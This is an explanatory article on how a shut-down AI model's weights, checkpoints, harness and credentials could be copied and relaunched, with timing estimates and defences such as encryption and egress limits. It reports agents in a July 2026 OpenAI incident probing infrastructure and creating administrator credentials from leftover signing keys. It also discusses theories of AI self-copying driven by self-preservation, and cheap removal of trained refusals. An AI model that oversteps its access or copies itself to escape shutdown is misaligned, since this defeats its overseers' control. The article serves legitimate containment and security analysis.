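# Copying and Restoring AI Model Weights: How a Shut-Down System Can Be Relaunched and How to Prevent It

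## What is copied when an AI system is copied

An AI model is stored as a set of files. They consist almost entirely of weights, the numbers the model learned in training, which determine its output for a given input. Developers routinely copy these files to serve many users at once and to guard against disk failures. Anyone with a copy, enough of the code that runs it, and suitable hardware can start the model again after its developer has stopped it. This is called redeployment, and it matters most for a contained system, one that its developer has isolated, restricted or shut down so that it cannot act outside set limits.

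A program can exist as a file in storage and, while it runs, as a process in a machine's memory. Stopping the program ends the process but leaves the file, which is why a person who closes a word processor can open it again the next morning. Removing a program permanently means erasing every copy of the file, including backups and copies on machines that belong to someone else. Likewise, cutting the power to a server that is running an AI model ends the work in its memory but leaves the weights on disk. After a security incident in July 2026, OpenAI withdrew an internal prototype, deactivating the model and encrypting it (OpenAI, 2026). Deactivation alone would have left usable files behind.

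After an AI system is switched off, a person who has its stored files and a reason to run them can relaunch it, even if the system could not get around an off switch itself. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) had a different worry. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, they granted that operators can easily interrupt current AI software, for example by powering down the hardware, but thought it a mistake to rely on this for a future AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly human ability at most cognitive tasks), which might understand its situation and find a way around the switch.

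### The parts of a deployed system

Weights do nothing until a program loads them into memory and carries out the arithmetic that turns an input into an output. Running a trained model this way is called inference, as distinct from training, and the program is called the inference code. The weights and inference code together make up the model.

An agent, which works through a long task by using tools, needs another layer of software around the model, called the harness. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering account of the company's hosted agents, describes the harness as a loop that calls the model and checks its reply for tool requests, such as running a command or editing a file. The harness routes each request to the machine that can carry it out and includes the result in the next call to the model, repeating this until the task ends. The model retains nothing between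 calls, so any continuity in the agent's work depends on records stored outside the model. In Anthropic's system, the main record is an append-only log of everything that happened in the session. The agent can also write notes to memory files for use in later sessions.

Engineers have deliberately made these records hard to lose. In Anthropic's first design, the log, the harness and the agent's workspace shared one container, an isolated software environment on a server, and the session was lost if the container failed. In the later design, the log sits outside the harness, so if the harness crashes, a new one can fetch the log and resume from the last event. OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK*, which announces a new version of the company's toolkit for building agents, describes a similar feature that saves the agent's state and can restore it in a fresh container. This is good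 engineering, but it makes it harder to keep an agent stopped, because the surrounding software can recover when someone kills the agent's process or destroys its container.

Copying a model's weights copies only some of its safeguards. The model's tendency to refuse certain requests is learned in training and is part of the weights, so the copy keeps it. Classifiers, which screen what goes into a model or comes out of it, are separate programs, so the copy lacks them unless the new operator adds some. An operator can also run the original model without classifiers, as OpenAI did in the July 2026 test to measure the models' full hacking ability.

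Credentials are the passwords, keys and access tokens an agent uses to reach other services. They are tiny compared with the weights, and they can make copying the weights unnecessary. In Anthropic's earlier design, code written by the model ran in the same container as the credentials. An attacker who obtained those tokens could start new, unrestricted sessions on the developer's own servers and give them work. Anthropic considered narrowing the tokens' permissions, but that would have meant assuming what an increasingly capable model could not do with a limited token. Its engineers instead made the tokens inaccessible from the environment where the model's code runs. Some are kept in a vault, and a separate proxy fetches them when a tool call needs one. Anyone shutting a system down has to revoke credentials as well as stop processes, because a valid token may open a new session on any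 part of the service that is still running.

### Which machines hold the weights

The parts usually sit on three kinds of machine, none of which belongs to the user. *Can we just pull the plug?*, an advocacy page on the dangers of advanced AI, notes that the most powerful systems people use on their phones run in corporate data centres, so turning off the phone does not turn off the AI.

| Machine | What it usually holds | What survives its destruction |
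|---|---|---|
| Inference server | Weights and inference code | The weights on other inference servers and in storage |
| Agent-loop server | Harness | The session log, if it is stored elsewhere, from which a new harness can resume |
| Sandbox | The agent's working files and the code it writes | The model, the harness and any records outside the sandbox |

A sandbox is an isolated environment where an agent's commands and code run. Inspect, the model-testing software from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), keeps inference separate from the sandbox where tool calls run. Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it. The weights must be where inference happens because the model's computations use them to produce every piece of text, so the sandbox does not need them here.

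An agent can break out of its sandbox without taking its weights. It may be acting on machines across the internet, but the model still runs on the developer's inference servers, so stopping inference there stops the agent. Ordinary programs it left running elsewhere would continue, but without the model to direct them. The agent itself could continue only if someone or something had already copied the weights to another machine or had access to a server still running them. Anyone investigating an escape therefore has to establish separately whether the agent got out of the sandbox and whether the weights were copied.

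This division is common but not guaranteed. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, also titled *The next evolution of the Agents SDK*, notes that the harness and sandbox can run on the same machine or separately. Someone running a downloaded model on a workstation may have all three functions on that machine, where a sandbox escape could bring the weights within reach. Inside a developer's research network, the separation between the sandbox and the weights depends on network rules and permissions. Anthropic's engineers split their system mainly to let sessions survive crashes, keep credentials out of reach and speed up replies, rather than to protect weights. The median wait for the first piece of output fell by roughly 60%.

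The model, harness and notes can belong to different parties. OpenAI's developer guide *Sandbox Agents* covers agents whose harness runs in the customer's own application, and points to another service for customers who want OpenAI to manage the harness. A developer that withdraws a model can stop inference on its own servers, but a customer's harness and notes may remain intact and usable with a different model or a relaunched copy of the old one.

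### How large the weights are

The weights are the hardest of these parts to replace, because new weights require another training run, whereas a competent programmer can write another harness. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, says that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the processors that do most AI computation, while running it afterwards takes a single cluster of only a few.

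The size of the file follows from a simple formula:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A parameter is one of the model's learned numbers, and the bytes per parameter depend on how precisely the file records each one. The weights of a model with one trillion parameters take up one terabyte (1 TB) at one byte per parameter, 2 TB at two bytes, and 0.5 TB at half a byte. The count has to include every parameter, even in designs that use only a fraction of them for any given word, because the model may use the others for the next word.

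Barnett puts the weights of the top open models, those whose developers publish the weights for download, at around 1 TB, which fits on one consumer disk drive. Developers of closed models mostly do not publish parameter counts, so this figure is only a guide to their size. A checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights from one moment in training, can be considerably larger if it also includes the data needed to continue training, because common training methods keep several additional numbers for each parameter.

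There is rarely just one file of model weights. Barnett points out that ordinary training spreads many instances of the weights across different hardware and saves numerous checkpoints. A checkpoint from shortly before the end of training may be nearly as capable as the finished model, so a developer that secures only the final version may leave a similarly capable one available to relaunch.

### Who could start the system again

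Four actors could relaunch a contained system: its developer, an insider, a thief and the system itself. They start from very different positions.

The developer already has every part and the hardware to run them. It may decide to restart the system after careful thought or under commercial pressure, or it may restart it by accident if an automated job still refers to the old files. Outsiders judging whether a shutdown will last therefore need to count the developer among those who might restart the system. Writing about agreements between states, Barnett warns that a developer might try to extract weights from hardware meant to secure them, and would find this much easier than an external party would.

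An insider is an employee or contractor who acts without the organisation's authority but with some of its access. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy raised the possibility that an employee might deliberately release a system for ideological reasons. They also expected any laboratory with a working AGI prototype to attract espionage, through which a thief could obtain a copy. The thief would have to find hardware and perhaps adapt some code to run the copy, but the developer's off switch would not work on it.

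The fourth actor, peculiar to AI, is the system itself. Babcock and colleagues suggested that an advanced system might copy itself onto internet-connected computers or embed dormant copies in firmware, the built-in software of hardware devices. They drew this from the theory of "basic AI drives", which holds that a system with almost any goal will tend to preserve itself, since it can hardly achieve the goal once it no longer exists. Their 2016 paper argued more broadly that such a system would have reason to keep similar systems in existence, because they could pursue the same goals. On that view, a fresh copy serves as well as the original. These arguments were theoretical and had no experiments behind them. The firmware scenario also fits today's models badly, because firmware chips typically store megabytes and could not hold a terabyte of weights.

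The four actors can overlap. Babcock and colleagues focused largely on systems that persuade or trick people, and they noted that the action which releases a system may look harmless to the person who performs it, so that person would be an insider without knowing it. The actors also require different defences. Encrypting the stored weights stops a thief who gets the files without the key, but it does not stop a developer that holds the key and decides to relaunch the system.

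### What Babcock and colleagues asked of a container

In a 2016 paper, Babcock and colleagues listed six requirements for a container in which an AGI could be tested safely. A container, as they define it, adds to or changes the software the AI runs on to guarantee the properties that developers rely on during a test.

The container should block every channel into or out of the system that the developers did not intend. Besides internet access, the paper mentions radio interference, deleted files that remain readable in a disk's free space, and any information that persists between tests. Logs and debugging tools must show the computation accurately, so the system must have no direct control over them. Automatic checks, or tripwires, should shut the system down when it behaves abnormally. A rerun on the same inputs should give the same result, and experiments that share hardware or run at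 the same time should have no way to communicate. Operators must also be able to securely reset the hardware to a pristine state after a test, so the system must never get device access that would let it rewrite firmware.

Disconnecting the computer from every network meets only some of these requirements, because it doesn't protect the test data or the hardware. Babcock and colleagues knew of no software that met all six, so they proposed layering several imperfect barriers and using intrusion detection to catch a system that got through one of them. In 2017 they classed software sandboxes, firewalls and virtual machines as "light" containment, which they considered practical enough for researchers to adopt but unlikely to hold a superintelligent system.

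Babcock and colleagues' 2017 design runs the AI itself inside the container, whereas the sandbox of a present-day hosted agent encloses only the place where the agent's code executes. Resetting that sandbox, however thoroughly, therefore erases none of the weights. Even in the 2017 design, secure reset covers the test hardware but not the storage from which the developer loaded the system. If anything, the design's reproducibility requirement is a reason to keep a copy, because nobody can rerun a system without one. Babcock and colleagues divided the containment problem into seven subproblems, including threat modelling, human factors and tripwires, but none of them covers who may keep, load or erase the saved files after a test has gone wrong.

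## What the holder of code, weights or a snapshot can do

A leftover piece of a contained system may be a working copy by itself, or it may be unusable without another piece. Developers need to know which pieces work alone to decide what to secure first. The table assumes that the holder has suitable hardware or can rent it.

| Holding | What runs at once | What is missing | Cost of the missing part |
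|---|---|---|---|
| Training code and know-how | Nothing | Weights, training data, a large cluster | A new training run, which produces a different model |
| Final weights | The finished model, once inference code loads it | The developer's code, harness and external safeguards | Little for a conventional design, more for an unusual one |
| Earlier checkpoint | A less finished version of the model | The rest of the training | Small near the end of training, very large near the start |
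| Checkpoint with data for resuming training | The same version as the checkpoint alone | Training code, training data, a cluster | The remaining computation, with a smoother start |
| Fine-tuning add-on | Nothing | The model it modifies | A free download if that model is open, otherwise a second theft |
| Agent snapshot that includes weights | The agent, partway through its task | Passwords and tokens that still work | New logins for the services it was using |
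| Agent snapshot without weights | Nothing | Access to a model | A paid account, a stolen one or a copy of the weights |
| Harness and valid credentials | The original model, on the developer's servers | Control over the model | None until the developer cuts off access |

### Know-how without weights

Training code produces weights but does not contain them, so someone who has only the code cannot run the model. They would have to repeat the training, which would produce a new model with different weights. That would not relaunch the contained system, although the new model might be just as capable and dangerous.

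*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the US research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), defines an algorithmic insight as a technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves AI systems. It argues that a stolen training recipe is valuable only to someone with enough computing power, data and engineering talent to carry it out. The Chinese developer DeepSeek gives some idea of the expense. It reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model, but that figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and outside analysts put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

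Using a stolen recipe does get cheaper over time. Across language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. A recipe can also be used to train more than one model, whereas a weight file contains only the model its developer trained. But the weight file offers what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call "immediate, deployable capability", without further research.

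Know-how is harder to secure than weights. A developer can keep weights on secure servers and off laptops, as RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends, but know-how is spread across code, documents, chat messages and the memories of the people who do the work. It can also be short enough to pass on in conversation, which a limit on outgoing data would not prevent. Participants in the RAND study said that the central idea of the transformer, the design behind most current language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

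Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), which extend RAND's scale for protecting weights. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | An amateur with several days and up to $1,000 | Intrusion detection, monitoring of important devices |
| ISL2 | A professional hacker with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it, exit procedures for departing staff |
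| ISL3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments for information, no personal devices for AI research |
| ISL4 | A state operation with 100 people, a year and up to $10 million | Production networks cut off from outside, two-person access, strict travel rules |
| ISL5 | A top-priority state operation with 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion | No remote work on protected insights, living quarters on site |

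At ISL5, nobody could belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, which would be awkward for researchers, who often need to combine ideas from several areas. The levels are based on the judgement of 20 experts, a literature search and the authors' own experience, not on tests against real attackers. The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels. They disagreed more about the higher levels, where some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that physical measures such as acoustic shielding were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence work considered them essential for defending against states.

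After an incident, a developer can encrypt every weight file it has. Its researchers will still remember how they trained the model.

### Weights without the developer's code

The holder of a finished model's weights still needs inference code to run it. This is a small obstacle for a conventional design, because free programs such as vLLM already run many published open models. The holder has to give the program a description of how the model's layers fit together and the tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers the model takes as input. Developers often store both alongside the weights.

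If the description of the layers is missing, the names and sizes of the arrays in the weight file reveal much of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also point out that access to weights can expose some of the innovations used to make them. A missing tokenizer is harder to reconstruct, because the weights do not directly record which number stands for which piece of text. If the design is unusual, someone would have to write new code and test whether it works.

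The copy may well run more slowly than the original and cost more per answer, because its holder lacks the developer's techniques for serving the model efficiently. An agent built on it may also do worse at first with a home-made harness. Despite these drawbacks, the holder still has a working model.

### Earlier and resumable checkpoints

An earlier checkpoint is a complete set of weights, and the same inference code usually runs it. How useful it is depends on when the developer saved it. After the main training run, a model is good at continuing text but often poor at following instructions, and it may have had little training to refuse requests. Developers add much of this behavior later, in post-training, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe as typically cheap for the capability it adds. Someone with a checkpoint from the end of the main run and a good post-training recipe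 therefore avoids most of the expense of training.

A model's behaviour can change between checkpoints, as can its ability. When OpenAI investigated the July 2026 incident, it reviewed the reasoning its models had written during training and found that attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure became more frequent over one of the runs that contributed to the internal model. An earlier checkpoint from that run might probe less, but further training of the same kind could make probing more frequent again, so it would be risky to treat the checkpoint as harmless.

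The extra data in a resumable checkpoint is mostly two running averages per parameter, which common training algorithms use to set the size and direction of the next adjustment. If the checkpoint stores the weight and both averages at four bytes each, it takes up 12 bytes per parameter, or 12 TB for a model with one trillion parameters. A copy of the same model used only for inference takes up 1 to 2 TB.

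The extra data is convenient for further training but not necessary. A holder without it can start the averages from zero, and the algorithm rebuilds them as training proceeds, perhaps with some instability at first. People who retrain downloaded open models routinely do this, because developers usually publish only the weights. Deleting the averages while keeping the weights would therefore save disk space but do little to prevent further training.

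### Fine-tuning add-ons

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on selected data. It can produce a whole new set of weights, but a cheaper method called low-rank adaptation leaves the original weights alone and stores a small correction to them. Suppose one of the model's arrays, W, has d rows and k columns. The add-on contains two thin arrays, B with d rows and r columns, and A with r rows and k columns, and the modified model uses

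W′ = W + BA

For a d × k array, the add-on stores r(d + k) numbers instead of dk. If d and k are both 8,192 and r is 16, it stores 262,144 numbers instead of 67,108,864, or 1/256 as many. At the same ratio and precision, an add-on for a 1 TB model would take about 4 GB.

Those 4 GB can't run on their own. The correction fits the particular numbers in W, and applying it to an unrelated model would produce nonsense or an error. Locking down every copy of the original model therefore disables all its add-ons too. That is impossible if the original is an open model, so the small file becomes the part worth guarding. The small file may also account for much of the modified model's danger, because an add-on can store the result of post-training, which OpenAI says shapes much of a model's behaviour.

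### A snapshot of a running agent

Someone who starts a model from its weights alone gets a system with no record of what an earlier copy was doing. A full snapshot can also include the agent's task, its notes, the files it was editing and the history of its actions, so an agent that stopped halfway through an intrusion could resume from that point. The history matters more than an exact image of the server's memory, because most of that memory holds intermediate results that the model calculated from the text so far, and a new server can recalculate them from a complete log.

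On a hosted service, a snapshot of the agent's workspace normally doesn't include the weights, so its holder needs access to a model to run the agent again, though not necessarily the same model.

An agent's notes can be very useful. Anthropic had its models play the deck-building game *Slay the Spire* with and without note files. The files improved the performance of Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, three times as much as that of Claude Opus 4.8. This was the company's own test on a single game, but it suggests that stronger models may benefit more from saved notes. Other contents of a snapshot become outdated because passwords change, access tokens expire, and the machines the agent was using may no longer exist.

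### Safeguards that stay behind

A typical AI service checks the customer's account, screens the request, runs the main model, screens the answer and keeps a record. The main model's weights are used only to run that model. Someone who copies them would have to rebuild the other parts of the service, which a thief has little reason to do.

Anthropic says its Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5 is for general use, while Mythos 5 is for a restricted group of customers and has safeguards lifted in some areas. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about subjects such as cyberattacks or biology, the less capable Opus 4.8 answers instead. Nachez, in *Same model, different safeguards*, describes these safeguards as applied when the model runs and separate from the weights. A thief who took the weights behind Fable 5 would therefore have Mythos 5, without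 its customer restrictions or the 30-day retention of traffic that Anthropic requires for both.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a strategy of combining safeguards in training, deployment and monitoring after release. A copy of the weights keeps only the safeguards added in training. Developers who release weights openly face the same problem without any theft. AISI notes that they permanently lose the ability to control access, improve safeguards on copies already in use or withdraw the model. Hadley (2026), in *Guardrails Under Test*, draws the same contrast with hosted models, whose developers keep these abilities and can also see who is using the models and for what.

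Evaluators can switch these outer safeguards off to see what a model can do. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by AISI and its US counterpart, examined the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to TechInformed, the US closed models used for comparison ran with their system-level safeguards disabled, although the public versions have them enabled. Such results are a better guide to what a stolen copy could do than tests of the public product.

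The harness can make a large difference too, as can the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user's request. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model compromised infrastructure outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall to less than 1% of its previous level when the model ran with the harness and system prompt of Codex, the company's coding product, instead of the lighter prompts used in research. These results come from OpenAI itself and cover one type of evaluation, but they suggest that a product's good record may depend partly on software that a copy would lack.

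### Training refusals out

A copied model still refuses the requests it was trained to refuse, but the holder of the copy can remove those refusals with further training, much as the developer added them. The holder doesn't need the developer's permission or its original training data.

In an independent evaluation, researchers from Constellation, Brown University and other institutions needed less than $500 of computing and about ten hours to reduce refusals by Kimi K2.5, an earlier open model from Moonshot AI, according to Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*. Refusals fell from 100% to 5%, with core capabilities intact, according to a machine-written digest, *Automated draft from LLL*. Both accounts are second-hand, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. The cost is so far below that of training a frontier model that even a large error would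 not change the conclusion.

Researchers have tried to make refusals survive retraining. *Fool's Gold* (2026), which proposes a defence of its own, reviews this work and reports that attackers can defeat existing defences, and keep the model capable, by adapting their training to each one. Trained refusals may delay a careless thief, but they are weak evidence that stolen weights are safe.

### Continuing on the developer's own servers

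A system can keep running outside its developer's control even if its weights never leave the developer's servers. Its harness, the program that calls the model, may run on a rented machine elsewhere and use a valid key to reach the model through the developer's own service. A check for large outgoing transfers would miss this, because only the program and the key have moved.

Criminals already use other people's model access in this way. Shivam (2026), writing about a report from the security company CrowdStrike, describes "LLMjacking", in which attackers take over a company's access to language models and leave it with the bill. Pillar Security, another security company, documented a campaign in which different participants found exposed AI services, checked that they worked and resold the access. Humans run these operations, mostly to get free computing, but an agent's harness could use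 the same kind of access.

Such a holder is in a weaker position than someone with the weights. They cannot retrain the model beyond what the service allows, and every request passes through machines where the developer can record or refuse it. Classifiers may also block some requests, unless the key gives access to an internal research service that runs without them. The models in the July evaluations ran without classifiers. If the developer later sells access to the model, an ordinary paid account would be enough to relaunch the agent.

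Cancelling a stolen credential works only if the holder cannot make another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents reached credentials for several of OpenAI's internal systems during the July incident. In a separate run, agents using a different internal model found signing-key material left by earlier activity and used it to create a new administrator credential. OpenAI observed that these agents did not need to maintain hidden access, because they could generate new credentials at any time. The developer then has to replace the signing key, since the holder can use the old one to replace any credential the developer cancels.

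## Estimating how quickly a copy could be running

A rough estimate of how soon someone could relaunch a contained system adds up five steps:

launch time = access + transfer + hardware + loading + harness

Access is the time to get readable weights, including any decryption key. Transfer is the time to move the files to the machines that will run them. Hardware is the time to find and prepare enough GPUs. Loading is the time from starting the inference program until the model can answer a request. The last term is the time to connect a harness, which applies only if the holder wants an agent.

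The sum applies when each step starts only after the previous one finishes, as in an improvised relaunch. It overstates the time a prepared relaunch would take, because someone who plans ahead can rent servers while the files are still being transferred, or before touching them, so the two steps together take only as long as the slower one. The worked example below uses a model with one trillion parameters stored at one byte each, which takes up 1 TB.

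### Moving the files

A terabyte is eight trillion bits. Dividing that by the speed of the connection gives the transfer time.

| Connection speed | Time to move 1 TB |
|---|---|
| 100 Gbit/s | 80 seconds |
| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes |
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days |

Real transfers are somewhat slower, because connections rarely sustain their full speed. A data centre's own links are far faster than 1 Mbit/s, so the last row applies only where the developer has set a strict egress limit, a cap on how much data may leave.

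Transferring weights within a cluster can take almost no time. *fabric-lib* (Licker, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at the AI company Perplexity that sends new weights for trillion-parameter models from training GPUs to inference GPUs in 1.3 seconds. *FlashBoot* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports copying DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model with an 805 GB checkpoint, from one running server to eight others in about 0.3 seconds. On the same machines, the conventional method needed 10 to 110 seconds of preparation before it moved any weights. Both results depend on special networks within a cluster or a single rack, so they are of little relevance to theft over the internet, but a developer that still has one running copy can put the weights on more servers almost immediately.

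### Loading the weights

Starting a model from its stored files is called a cold start. *InstantInfer* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that cold starts with standard software took about 50 seconds for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, 160 seconds for models with around 70 billion and 300 seconds for models with more than 400 billion. For one 30-billion-parameter model, the inference program vLLM took 26 seconds to start its processes, 58 to set up the model and load its weights, and 23 to prepare the GPUs to run it efficiently. The time spent reading weights grows in proportion to file size, according to *Breaking the Ice* (2026).

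Slow storage can make loading take much longer. In a test described in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a 16 GB model took 201 seconds to start on the first read from a shared network drive and 139 seconds from local storage. It took 11 seconds once the server had the files in memory. If the extra time grew in proportion to file size, a first start from the same storage would take two to three hours for a 1 TB model. Loading the weights could therefore take longer than downloading them if a thief has a fast connection but slow disks.

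At the fast end, Zhu and colleagues loaded DeepSeek-V4-Pro from disk onto four GPUs in 73 to 117 seconds with existing software. Their own loader took 2.1 seconds, not counting the disk read, which took about a minute and runs in the background while the rest of the program starts. So far, their loader works with only one family of models. Still, Zhu and colleagues calculate that the hardware could move each GPU's share of the weights from the server's memory in about 1.2 seconds, so most of the delay in existing loaders comes from software and may well shrink.

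Once the weights load quickly, the rest of the start-up becomes the bottleneck. Much of that time is spent recording the sequences of operations that the GPUs will repeat for every piece of output. *Foundry* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) saved these recordings in advance and cut the initialisation of a 235-billion-parameter model from 10 minutes to 3.9 seconds.

Companies want fast restarts because servers fail often. *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (Saereesitthipitak, Feigin and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,762 restarts in 18 weeks on an NVIDIA cluster of about 900 GPUs, with a median recovery time of 3.5 minutes. The paper also tests several faster methods, and the table gives the results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, on eight B200 GPUs running vLLM.

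| What is ready before the restart | Time until the model can serve |
|---|---|
| Weights in the server's main memory | 156.5 seconds |
| Full snapshot of the inference program, including weights | 189.7 seconds |
| Snapshot without weights, which load alongside it | 50.0 seconds |
| Snapshot without weights, which are still in GPU memory | 25.7 seconds |
| Second copy of the program on standby, sharing the weights | 5.4 seconds |

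The full snapshot was slower than an ordinary restart because the restoring tool copies GPU memory back in sequence and leaves much of the connection idle. A model with 27 billion parameters had far less to copy, and its full snapshot took 40.5 seconds, compared with 106.4 seconds for the ordinary restart.

The standby result matters most for a shutdown. To imitate a failure, Saereesitthipitak and colleagues killed every process of the main inference program. The standby program was already on the same GPUs and a separate service had kept the weights in GPU memory, so the model was available again within seconds. An operator who killed only the main program on such a cluster would interrupt the model for about five seconds.

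These snapshots are taken before the model receives any requests, so they do not preserve an agent's unfinished work. NVIDIA's system instead feeds interrupted requests through the model again, which typically takes seconds. Other prototypes save the work itself. The system in *ModelLess* (2026) can pause a model partway through an answer and resume it later. In tests with settings that make the output repeatable, the answer continued exactly as it would have without the pause. The two-GPU prototype in *Concordia* (Gan, 2026), built for long-running agents, took about 1.5 seconds to restore service after a failure.

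Tools for saving and restoring GPU state are improving quickly. In April 2026, Liu and colleagues noted that NVIDIA's tool for saving GPU state did not yet support a kind of shared memory that models need when they run across several GPUs. By September, Saereesitthipitak and colleagues had written software to work around its gaps in multi-GPU support and were restoring models on eight GPUs.

### How many GPUs one copy needs

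A copy needs enough GPU memory for its weights and for its working data. Most of the working data is the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for each conversation so that the model need not recalculate them for every new word. If the operator leaves 20% of the memory for working data, the minimum is:

GPUs per copy = size of weights ÷ (0.8 × memory per GPU), rounded up

GPU servers commonly hold eight GPUs each, so the practical minimum is often higher.

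| GPU | Memory | Minimum for 1 TB of weights | In whole servers of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H800 | 80 GB | 16 | 16 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 9 | 16 |
| B300 | 288 GB | 5 | 8 |

The 20% allowance is a rule of thumb, but the formula's results agree with practice. vLLM's *Kimi K2 Instruct*, a guide to running a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter, lists 16 H800 or H200 GPUs as the smallest installation. The larger Kimi K3 takes up 1.56 TB, for which the formula gives seven B300s or 25 H100s. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) recommends eight B300s, and Hyperstack, which rents out GPUs, ran the model on 32 H100s.

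Storing the weights at half a byte per parameter roughly halves the requirement. NVIDIA gives configurations for Kimi K2.6, a later model in the K2 series, that run each copy at roughly that precision on four B200s or eight H200s.

Commercial services often use far more GPUs than a thief would need to run one copy for a single purpose, because spreading the model out lets them serve more customers at once and lowers the cost of each answer. LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes running Kimi K2 across 128 H200s, eight times the minimum in vLLM's instructions. NVIDIA's configurations for Kimi K3 use 32 H200s, 48 GB200s or 16 GB300s.

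Training a frontier model takes far more hardware than running one copy of it. Barnett's figures for a frontier training run are 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs. If each copy needs 16 GPUs, a developer that switched the training cluster to inference could run 625 or 6,250 copies at once. If each copy needs eight, the developer could run 1,250 or 12,500.

Each copy can also run many agents, because it can process many requests at once. In a test by Saereesitthipitak and colleagues, one copy of the open model GLM-5.2 on eight GPUs had room for 55 requests, each of about 33,000 tokens (word fragments). With that capacity, 12,500 copies could handle nearly 700,000 requests at once. A different model or longer tasks would change the figure a lot, but a training cluster could still run a very large number of agents.

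The difference in scale also limits what governments can achieve by monitoring large clusters. Barnett argues that restricting the training of dangerous models is much easier than restricting their use. Once such a model exists, inspectors would have to watch every installation able to run it, and an installation able to run a 1 TB model could be as small as a single server.

### Three relaunches compared

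The same calculation gives very different times for a developer restarting its own model, a thief with a full set of weights, and someone who has only the training code. The estimates below are for the 1 TB example, except the retraining estimate, which uses figures for the older and smaller DeepSeek-V3.

| Step | Developer with files and servers | Thief with rented GPUs | Holder of training code |
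|---|---|---|---|
| Access | None if staff hold the key | Unknown | None |
| Transfer | None, or seconds within a cluster | 13 minutes at 10 Gbit/s, 93 days at 1 Mbit/s | None |
| Hardware | None if GPUs are free | None if rented beforehand, otherwise unknown | A training cluster |
| Retraining | None | None | About 12 days on 10,000 GPUs |
| Loading | Seconds to about 5 minutes | About 11 minutes in one comparable case | Minutes |
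| Harness | Already connected | Minutes with existing software | Minutes with existing software |
| Longest step | Loading | Access, or transfer under an egress limit | Obtaining a cluster and retraining |
| Control that lengthens it | Withholding the decryption key | Egress limit | Restricting access to large clusters |

A developer using ordinary software needs about five minutes to start a copy from stored files, and nearly all of that time is spent loading them. If its GPUs are running another model, replacing that model adds only a slight delay. Yuan and colleagues' system replaced one running model with another on the same GPUs, with an interruption in service 4.6 to 11.8 times shorter than with standard software.

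Slowing down the loading would be a poor safeguard, since it would add a few minutes at best and hamper recovery from ordinary failures. The developer can add much more time to the access step, which otherwise takes none, by encrypting the stored weights. If the people who want to restart the model don't have the key, the launch has to wait until they persuade someone who does. Encryption can add this delay after a shutdown like OpenAI's in July 2026, provided the company also clears the weights from memory and stops any standby programs.

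The best evidence of how quickly a thief could load a model comes from a legitimate deployment. On 28 July 2026, a day after vLLM announced support for Kimi K3, Hyperstack started the 1.56 TB model on 32 H100 GPUs, which were not on vLLM's list of suitable hardware. The model was live 11 minutes after the software containers started. It answered questions and used two tools in one turn, so running it in an agent harness would have taken little more setup. The hardware cost $64 an hour, or about $1,500 a day. This is a single run reported by Hyperstack, which sells GPU time, and the 11 minutes exclude finding the servers and downloading the weights. At 10 Gbit/s, the download would add about 21 minutes.

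By the same estimate, a thief with servers ready and a 10 Gbit/s connection could have the 1 TB model running within half an hour of reaching the weights. Under a 1 Mbit/s egress limit, the thief would need three months, more than 5,000 times as long, and the security team would have more chances to notice the transfer. The limit has no effect on a disk that someone carries out of the building. Once the files have arrived elsewhere, the developer can no longer slow the remaining steps, and only the company renting out the GPUs could still refuse or disconnect the thief.

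Someone who has only the code would have to retrain the model, which takes so long that the other steps barely affect the total time. DeepSeek reported a cost of $5.6 million for the final training run of its V3 model. At Hyperstack's price, which works out at $2 per GPU-hour, that would buy 2.8 million GPU-hours. Using them would take about 12 days on 10,000 GPUs, or ten years on the 32 GPUs that Hyperstack used to run Kimi K3.

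Even 12 days is optimistic, because V3 came out in December 2024 and a current frontier model probably takes considerably more computing to train. A team using someone else's code would also probably have some failed attempts. An egress limit does little to protect something as small as code. The holder's obstacle is getting access to a large cluster, which chip tracking and checks on cloud customers could make harder.

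Better training methods will weaken that barrier. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. After one year, matching V3 on 32 GPUs would still take more than three years at the slow rate, but about two months at the fast rate. This range is too wide to predict a date. Someone with stolen code would also have to learn the newer methods, since the code would include only those in use when it was stolen.

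### Where the estimate could be wrong

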